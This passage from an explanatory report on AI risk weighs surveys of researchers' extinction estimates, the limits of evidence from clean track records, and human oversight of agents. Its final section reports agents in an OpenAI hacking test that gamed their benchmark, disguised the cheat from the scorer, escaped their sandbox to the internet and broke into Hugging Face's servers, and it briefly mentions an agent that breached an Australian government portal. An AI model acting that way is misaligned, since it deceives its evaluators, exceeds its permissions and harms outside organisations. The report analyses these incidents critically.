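Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. In the survey, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, which the abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it. For scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 58% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among people who knew that term at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 20 to 25 people knew the term that well, so the 15% is three or four people.

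The same pattern would appear if people learned about AI safety because they were already worried. A student frightened by the idea of an AI catastrophe might apply for a safety fellowship and learn what instrumental convergence means in the first week, while a student who finds the idea silly might never have a reason to look the term up. Ten years later, the second student would know less and worry less than the first, but ignorance wouldn't have caused the scepticism.

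The few safety researchers in the sample could account for much of the pattern. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23. If seven safety researchers scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and familiarity varied about as much as the other answers did, those seven would produce a correlation of nearly −0.2. That would happen even if familiarity made no difference among the rest of the sample.

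The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with practical machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could equally use Field's reasoning to argue that people worry because they don't understand how the systems work. Field attributes this gap to the concerned participants' interest in future systems rather than existing ones. That is reasonable, but sceptics may also know less about safety because they are interested in other things.

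Self-selection can strongly affect a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at Harvard University for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something comparable. The average answer was 50.5% before the event began, so nothing said there could have influenced it. AI researchers gave an average of 16.2% when they answered a very similar question in 2023. The study names self-selection as a likely cause of the gap, but warns that the wording and answer format differed slightly and that AI had advanced in the meantime.

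Selection probably explains more of the difference than ignorance does, but both could contribute, and Field's data can't show which matters more. A better test would be to ask students the same questions before they choose a speciality and again several years later.

### What comes to mind first

A far larger survey gives a different picture of AI researchers because it let them answer in their own words. Karanam describes it in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into topics by hand.

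Karanam doesn't say when the researchers answered. Coding the answers took a summer, and the article appeared in October 2025, so the team must have had the answers by the summer of 2025.

| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Performance, including made-up answers | 4.0% |
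| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Security | 1.2% |

Few researchers mentioned existential risk when the survey asked for their greatest worry. It came sixteenth out of 50 topics, and the share who mentioned it was about the same in universities and in industry. Karanam concludes in the article's title that researchers aren't concerned about the existential threat, which is a broader claim than the survey supports.

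The 3.4% also leaves out closely related answers that the team coded as alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) or human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these topics add up to 10.4%, almost as much as malicious use. But the team could assign an answer to several topics, and the shares of all 50 topics add up to about 137%, so between 4.0% and 10.4% of answers fell under at least one of the four. The boundaries between topics are also blurry. The team filed "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under a separate topic called safety, and another coder might have filed it under existential risk.

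The practitioners' main worries are just as rare in this survey. Performance and privacy each appear in 4.0% of answers and security in 1.2%, so AI researchers' worries differ from those of both engineers and safety specialists. They worry more about how people will use AI. Nearly a quarter mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, though few specified the kind of misuse. One respondent said the danger was people deploying fairly "stupid" AI for their own benefit, not a superintelligence going rogue.

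### Asking for a number

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 and asked them how likely a catastrophe is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

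The latest survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding people it had invited by mistake.

| | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
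| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |

The median answer doubled from 5% to 10%, but opinion changed less than that suggests, and the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to give round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%.

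The researchers also disagree widely among themselves. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the 2024 answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher. News reports often quote a single number, which hides this spread, and some mislabel it. IFLScience called the 5% from 2023 a mean, though the mean was more than three times as high.

The last two rows of the table show how much wording matters. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better than people, they should also be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the researchers put the second milestone 69 years after the first, and in 2024 they put it 56 years after. AI Impacts acknowledges that the two wordings always get very different answers. The team isn't sure why, though Portfolio mentions differences in the definitions and in how the survey asks the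 questions. People may judge "every task" by what a computer could do in principle, but think of nurses, judges and plumbers when asked about "every occupation".

Wording matters less for the worst outcomes. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave such outcomes at least about a 10% chance, so a large share took the possibility seriously however the question was worded.

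### Misinformation first, extinction at 5%

About half of AI researchers give extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance, but only 3.4% name existential risk as their greatest worry. Both can be true because a researcher can think extinction is possible and still worry more about something else. For example, a computer vision lecturer who recently spent an hour persuading her students that a video of a local politician was fake might write "misinformation" when the London team asks what worries her most. When AI Impacts asks for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, she might write 5% because she can't rule it out.

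An expert can consistently name misinformation as her biggest worry about AI and still give extinction at least a 5% chance. Which risk worries someone most and how likely a risk is are separate questions, two of the four that surveys on AI risk tend to blur. Misinformation is already happening, she sees it at work, and she can do something about it, while she may have no idea what to do about extinction. One newspaper could count her among the many experts who don't fear extinction, and another among the half who gave it at least a 5% chance in 2023.

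DailyAI reports that 86% of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey were concerned about deepfakes, far more than gave a high probability of extinction. The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* adds that 68% thought advanced AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but 48% of those optimists, or about a third of the whole sample, gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

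The news site Cybernews found something similar when it polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, and more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. The poll's examples of malicious use include biological weapons, so a researcher could have had the same event in mind for both answers, such as a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

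Still, the difference between the questions may not explain everything. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 26% of researchers gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 25% chance. People who believe that would presumably name it as their greatest worry, but at most 10.4% of the London answers mentioned existential risk or a related topic. Perhaps worried people were more likely to answer the AI Impacts survey, or perhaps many researchers don't think of the outcome they estimated as something that could really happen to them. The lecturer who wrote "misinformation" probably hadn't worked out that her 5%, if it refers to extinction, amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

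### What critics say about the number

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says he declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions, because many took a "doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher believes. The complaint is fair for those questions, but the question that produced the 5% median was only about "future AI advances" and didn't require that assumption.

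Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objects that it asks about extinction without saying how it would happen, and he thinks such vague talk distracts from more urgent problems. Respondents may indeed have pictured different things, such as an engineered virus or a gradual loss of political control. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire without specifying its cause because they have records of past fires, but respondents had no such records for human extinction.

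Critics have also questioned the surveys' funding and who responds to them. AI Impacts has received money from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. She ignored her invitation and suspects that junior people and those eager to be heard are more likely to reply.

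Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, without excluding other subjects. She said her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think, and that she has written about the arguments against expecting extinction. In 2023 the team invited researchers from more conferences to address earlier complaints about small samples. It also found that most groups responded at similar rates. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written before the 2024 results came out, Grace says that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

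Similar response rates are reassuring, but worried people in each group may still have replied more often than their calmer colleagues. In 2024, about 760 people gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, which is under 4% of everyone the team invited. The true share would be that low if everyone who didn't reply would have given less than 10%, and about 96% if they would all have given at least 10%. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the 51% is a good estimate for the field only if the nine-tenths who didn't reply think much like those who did.

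The bias could run in either direction. Dietterich's refusal shows how a survey can lose sceptics. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably included too few people from the most advanced AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. That would make the forecast dates earlier, but the effect on the estimates of danger is unclear, since someone who expects very powerful AI may expect it to cure cancer or to kill everyone, or may think either is possible.

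### Safety specialists before ChatGPT

Two older surveys covered only people who worked on the long-term risks of AI. One, in May 2021, went to about 117 people, and 44 replied. Respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%, and individual answers ranged from about 2% to 96%. These are not estimates of the chance of extinction, because the question's wording, as one respondent noted, also covers a future that is far better than the present but could have been better still.

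The person who ran that survey, who worked in the field, had expected colleagues to be more worried. The prediction, made in 2017, was that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of drastic, permanent loss because of unsolved technical problems. Of the 19 respondents from those organisations, 11 (58%) did.

The other survey took place in August 2020, and 75 of 135 specialists answered. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a commentary published when the results came out, puts the median chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, with answers from 0.1% to 100%. The specialists also disagreed about what would go wrong. They gave similar weight to a superintelligent system that people can't control, a war that AI sets off, deliberate misuse and two other scenarios. Those in technical work leaned slightly towards technical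 failures, and those in policy towards war and misuse.

As Astral Codex Ten points out, the safety specialists surveyed in 2020 had built careers around the danger, so one would expect them to be more worried than other researchers. A survey from 2012 to 2014 had found such a gap. People in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields gave estimates of around 20%, while technical researchers gave around 7%. But the median AI researcher in December 2024 gave 10%, the same as the median safety specialist in 2020. The wording of the questions differed, and the specialists may have become more worried since 2020, so this doesn't prove that the groups have converged.

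Public statements from 2026 suggest that some specialists now put the risk well above 10%, though these statements don't show what specialists typically think. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as putting the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. The newspaper's summary gives the period as "this decade", which would leave little more than four years. In interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, while Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said roughly half.

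SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety team members were overrepresented. Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her salary.

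## Can daily experience reveal rare and severe risks?

Many safety specialists think there is a substantial chance of disasters that the online shop's engineer has never come close to seeing. She can learn a lot from a year of her refund agent's logs about faults that happen every week, but very little about an accident that happens once in ten years. Her year without a serious accident is therefore only weak evidence against the specialists' estimates, though she might give it more weight.

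### When to trust a hunch

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how badly experts can judge, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. They expected to disagree but settled on two main conditions. The environment must be regular enough that reliable signs come before an outcome, and the professional must have had plenty of practice with fast, clear feedback. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, so an experienced commander can learn to sense the danger. Traders have no such sign of where a share price will go, because if public information could predict the price, the price would already reflect it.

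The agent's formatting errors meet both conditions. Suppose it reads a British order dated 04/05 as 5 April instead of 4 May, and the payment system rejects the refund within a second. The error happens fifty times a day, always for the same reason, and the engineer knows almost at once whether her fix has worked. After a few weeks she can probably spot an order that will cause the error at a glance.

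A practitioner gets almost no practice at judging failures that happen about once a decade, such as the theft of a whole customer database. If such thefts occur at random, averaging one every ten years, she has a 74% chance of seeing none in three years and a 37% chance of seeing none in ten. Even if she sees one, the model, the staff and the thieves' methods may all have changed before the next.

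An engineer can't use her own confidence to tell whether a hunch is skilled. Kahneman and Klein point out that skilled and unskilled hunches feel the same, and that people can be very sure of a judgement because its evidence is consistent, even when the evidence is flimsy. Skill at one task also doesn't guarantee skill at a similar one. Auditors can be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Similarly, an engineer who can diagnose a software timeout from one line of a log may be less able to spot a patient thief.

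Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A clerk who refuses refunds that look fraudulent could make a milder version of his mistake. She can't tell an honest customer who gives up from a fraudster who does the same, so every refusal seems to confirm her judgement.

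Safety specialists don't meet the conditions for reliable intuition about rare disasters either. Kahneman and Klein cite research in which highly educated experts predicted long-term political events no better than newspaper readers did, and they conclude that the task is impossible. Forecasters of AI catastrophe get even less feedback. Specialists also had a mixed record on the tournament questions that now have answers. Engineers' lack of experience with disasters is therefore no reason to trust specialists' intuition about them.

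### What 10,000 clean refunds prove

Suppose the agent has handled 10,000 refunds without once exposing a customer's data. How often could it still be doing so in the long run? If every refund has the same probability p of exposing data, independently of the others, the chance of n clean refunds in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often look for the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

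(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to fellow surgeons, some of whom claimed series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They say it applies to series of more than 30 patients.

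For 10,000 clean refunds, the upper limit is 3 in 10,000, or 1 in 3,333. If the agent handles 1,000 refunds a day, then after ten clean days the engineer still can't rule out a rate of about two exposures a week. The true rate may be far lower than the limit, or zero. The limit means only that a higher rate would seldom produce 10,000 clean refunds in a row.

The table shows how little one team would notice at lower rates, and how many exposures 1,000 such teams would have between them.

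| True rate per refund | Chance that one team sees nothing in 10,000 refunds | Expected exposures across 1,000 teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,333 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 0.1 |

At a true rate of one in a million, engineers on about 990 of the 1,000 teams can truthfully say that they have never seen an exposure. If each exposure costs $4 million, the ten expected across all the teams would cost $40 million, an average of $40,000 per team. A specialist at the company that supplies the model could learn about all ten if the teams report them, and so take seriously a problem that very few customers have seen.

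The exposures probably wouldn't be evenly spread over time, because shops that rent the same model share its weaknesses. A thief who finds a trick that works on one agent can try it on the others the same night. An average of ten exposures per period could come from nine periods with none and one with a hundred.

Some risks are too rare for any shop to measure from its own records. The database theft in our earlier example had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each month. The engineer would need 3,000 months (250 years) without a theft to bring the rule's upper limit down to that figure.

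The rule can also be too pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that this pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities. Suppose a shop has two independent safeguards and each has passed 300 tests, so the upper limit on each failure rate is 1%. If both rates were that high, the chance of both safeguards passing all their tests would be 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400, rather than the one in 20 that the rule is supposed to allow.

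*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using outside information as well as the clean record, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". One reason is that supposedly neutral starting assumptions give conflicting answers. After 10,000 clean refunds, two common ones put the average failure rate at about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000. If the engineer knows that the agent has no access to customers' addresses, she can reasonably estimate the chance of it leaking one as much lower than either figure. For an AI catastrophe, though, people disagree about the outside information too, so including it won't settle their disagreement about the risk.

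Pooled records from many shops can also be used to build formulas, which often handle weak evidence more consistently than people do. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared formulas with professional judgement. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the professionals in 8, and the rest showed no difference. But a formula needs a large set of similar cases, and it becomes obsolete when conditions change.

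### A new model restarts the count

AI suppliers often replace their models. When that happens, the engineer's 10,000 clean refunds come from an agent she no longer runs. The new model may be more accurate on average and still have a weakness that the old one lacked. If the shop changes models every three months and handles 1,000 refunds a day, each model processes only about 90,000 refunds. The lowest limit she can put on one model's failure rate from her own records is then about 1 in 30,000.

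Wider permissions make the calculation unreliable even when the model stays the same. If the clerk stops checking payments above $500, a past year without large losses can't be used to predict what happens next. A clean record covers only what the agent was allowed to do at the time, which is another reason for the limits many teams place on their agents.

The assumption that each refund carries the same risk is false when there are attackers. An ordinary customer might happen to use a dangerous phrase once in a million conversations, but a thief who knows the phrase can use it every time.

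The old record still has some value. If the supplier has made only a small revision and the agent's permissions are unchanged, the engineer has good reason to expect similar behaviour. She has to judge how similar it will be, because she can't calculate that with the rule of three.

### Rare losses behind a button

People also tend to stop collecting evidence too soon. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students a series of choices between two gambles. Half read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press them as often as they liked to see what each paid before choosing one to play for real money.

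In one choice, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better, because the gamble loses 3.2 points on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned them by pressing the buttons.

The second group had pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability would predict. This is expected with small samples. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss, about 392 will see the loss once or never, 285 will see it twice, and 323 will see it more often. The average is still two losses per person, but more people see too few losses than too many.

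Hertwig and colleagues suggest that doctors and parents may disagree about vaccines partly because parents rely on what they read, while doctors also draw on experience. Parents can read that one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccination. Doctors know the same figure, but most have vaccinated many children without seeing one have a seizure. A specialist who reads about AI disasters and an engineer who has never experienced one may disagree for the same reason.

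The researchers thought the results called for a separate theory of how people choose from experience. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, replied that the students had simply seen too few rare outcomes. They reanalysed the original data and found that most choices made sense given what each student had seen. In their own experiment with 46 students, the students' probability judgements closely followed the observed frequencies, with a median correlation of 0.97.

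Fox and Hadar seem to have been mostly right that small samples explain why people choose differently when they experience odds than when they read about them. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. It found that small samples were the largest cause of the difference, but some of it remained even when the samples were almost perfectly representative.

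If they were, the engineer may be reasoning well from the little she has seen, and reports from other shops should improve her judgement. But the experiments used small stakes and counted events with a probability of up to 20% as rare, so they can't show how people learn about one-in-a-million events.

Specialists may err in the other direction, because they know AI catastrophes only from descriptions, and people who read the odds of a rare event tend to choose as if it were more likely than it is. However, the students who read the odds had correct figures, and nobody has those for an AI catastrophe.

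### Near misses that look like successes

Organisations can sometimes learn about a disaster from the times it almost happened. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations often fail to learn from near misses because they treat them as successes and then feel safer. Dillon and Tinsley use "near miss" more narrowly than this report does, to mean an event in which luck helped prevent a failure.

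In an initial study, students and people working for NASA judged a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. In later experiments, all participants saw the same failure data, but those who also read about near misses tended to choose the riskier option.

How a near miss affects later decisions depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines decisions about hurricanes and about an oil rig in the path of a storm. According to the summary quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015), people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur underestimate the next danger and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened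 tend to be more careful.

False alarms don't always make people complacent, either. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a study of South Carolina in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed the state and Hurricane Fran followed. The researchers found no sign that the first storm had made people less willing to evacuate for the second.

When the clerk cancels the $600 refund for a $60 kettle, she could accurately report either that the check worked or that the shop nearly lost $600. If the payment system holds every refund above $500, the cancellation is a fair reason for confidence, because the system will hold the next one too. If she only happened to glance at the right line, the shop was lucky, and the engineer should treat the case almost as seriously as a real loss.

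### Watching a machine that is usually right

The clerk is also more likely to miss a rare error if the agent is usually right, because people monitor a system less carefully when it seems reliable, which is called automation complacency. A related problem is automation bias, where people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. One is that people get less practice as a machine takes over more of the work, so they are least prepared to step in when they are most needed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using AI agents also wears down the attention and skill people need to oversee them.

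When the clerk caught 90% of the agent's 20 daily errors, two got through and cost the shop $160. Suppose a new agent makes only one error a day, but the clerk has grown used to approving everything and catches just 30%. On average, 0.7 errors a day now get through, so the shop gets fewer complaints. But if the remaining errors are unusual ones that cost $600 on average, the daily loss rises to $420.

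Mitchell and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading the requests, which is known as approval fatigue. Agents also produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can review them. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do exactly what its plan says or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

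The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train a system on users' approvals, and tired users approve anything that sounds fluent and confident, the training rewards fluent and confident explanations. Reviewers then find it even harder to notice a bad plan.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine get a page to judge, while people using an agent have to authorise actions in the middle of a long task. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The paper gives good reasons to expect worse oversight of agents, but it doesn't report an experiment or measure how much worse oversight becomes. Some of its evidence is also indirect, such as users' accounts of their own boredom and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI.

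A shop could measure this for itself by planting known errors in the agent's output, as the paper suggests, and seeing whether the clerk reviewing it catches them. This would also give her regular practice and quick feedback on errors she would otherwise rarely see. If she catches all 30 planted errors, the rule of three puts the upper limit on her miss rate at about 10%. That limit applies only to errors like the planted ones, and the next real error may be different.

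### What people think they can see

People can misjudge even how fast they work. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 real tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The developers could see straight away whether their code ran, but not how long the same task would have taken without AI.

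That measurement of speed is now out of date. In February 2026, METR reported that developers who returned for a later round took about 18% less time with AI, although the margin of error was wide enough that there may have been no gain. METR thought the result probably understated the benefit, because some developers had avoided submitting tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The original trial still shows that experienced people can be wrong about something they do every day if they have nothing to compare it with.

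Organisations may be similarly overconfident about how much they can see of what their agents do. In the survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers described by Help Net Security, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Both can be true, since a company may know which databases an agent can open without knowing what it did in them.

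An engineer can count a refund as clean only if she would have noticed a problem. If she can audit half of her 10,000 refunds, she has evidence about only 5,000, and the upper limit on the rate of problems rises from 1 in 3,333 to 1 in 1,667. Her evidence is even weaker if the actions she can't see are the unusual ones. Three in four organisations in the survey had noticed at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year, but respondents could report only what they knew about.

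### One in 100 or one in 100,000?

People who work closely with a machine sometimes foresee a disaster that their managers don't. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

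The shuttles had completed 24 missions before the accident, but this was hardly any evidence for the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights is almost 100% at that risk, and it is still 79% if the risk is 1 in 100.

The engineers had better evidence from the shuttle's parts. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. In one case the erosion went a third of the way through, and some people at NASA concluded that the seal had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were never designed to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. He also cited nearly 2,900 flights of other rockets, about one in 25 of which had failed. Outside information of this kind can make up for a short record.

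Hoske (2013), in *Lessons, opportunities from NASA*, reports that the former astronaut Mike Mullane blamed the disaster on "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a departure from the rules because it has done no harm so far. Earlier success may have contributed, since the Apollo Moon landings seem to have left NASA overconfident and careless, according to Jones (2019) in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*.

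By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two crews, or about one in every 68 flights, which is far closer to the engineers' estimate than to the managers'. But people remember Challenger because the engineers were right, and nobody keeps a list of their warnings that came to nothing. The case shows that practitioners can recognise a severe risk before it causes a disaster, especially when they can inspect the failing part, but not that they can recognise a danger that leaves them nothing to inspect.

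### What the engineer knows

Experienced practitioners often know things they can't easily put into words. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers went through specific cases with them and identified a range of signs, some of which had never appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so an outsider who reasoned from adult patients would have misread them.

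The shop's engineer may have similar knowledge. She may know that the agent makes more mistakes when the warehouse splits an order into two parcels, or that the stop button takes ten minutes to work because payments go out in batches. She may also know that the clerk approves everything after four on Fridays. A specialist who tests the model before release can't discover these facts, because they are about the shop. They matter even for severe risks, since a dangerous action usually has to get past a safeguard before it does much damage. If the specialist assumes that a person will review every action, the engineer can tell him how that review works in practice.

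Klein's "premortem" applies this knowledge to a disaster that hasn't happened. Before a project starts, the team imagines that it has already failed badly, and everyone has two minutes to write down why. They then take turns reading out their reasons, starting with the leader. The exercise is meant to bring out doubts that people tend to keep to themselves once an organisation has committed to a plan. If the shop tried it with the theft of its customer database, the engineer might mention the slow stop button and the clerk's Friday afternoons, but she still couldn't say whether the theft would happen once in ten years or once in a thousand.

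## Have scenarios once called speculative happened in real systems?

A speculative scenario is a course of events leading to severe harm that nobody has observed in full, though parts of it may have happened. One example is loss of control, in which AI agents act against people's wishes and nobody has a clear way to stop them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers during training and testing. None of the break-ins was a disaster, but several parts of the scenario occurred.

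### The agents' message board

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack before it decides what safeguards they need. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent must find a flaw in software and build a working attack. The agent works in a sandbox without internet access, and OpenAI switches off the safeguards that would normally block such work. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of them may be impossible.

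In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it on a service that many agents shared. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the service soon became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, some agents had used the service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed around that time.

In late June, agents gave themselves administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. Engineers found the takeover, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

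The agents were looking for anything that would help them pass ExploitGym, and some inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, might have it. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed, along with flaws in the platform, to get into the company's own systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

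Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe. On 20 July, after a separate alarm, OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had found among the agents' files, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI discovered it was the attacker. OpenAI told the public a day later.

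METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, then examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail anyone who obviously cheated, so they spent days working out how to disguise the cheat. Their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked.

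METR took no payment from OpenAI, but its agreement with the company covered only the agents' behaviour. The investigators didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the planned fixes, so most of the evidence on those points comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack, cut its research systems' internet access and moved risky work onto more isolated machines. It is also extending its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning. Staff are supposed to pause an experiment if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a serious alert. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the alarm on 27 June also reached people, and they let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise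 describes several signs that the company missed or didn't act on.

### A question about skin medicines

The agent that broke into an Australian government portal was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given it the task and that it was supposed to use published statistics.

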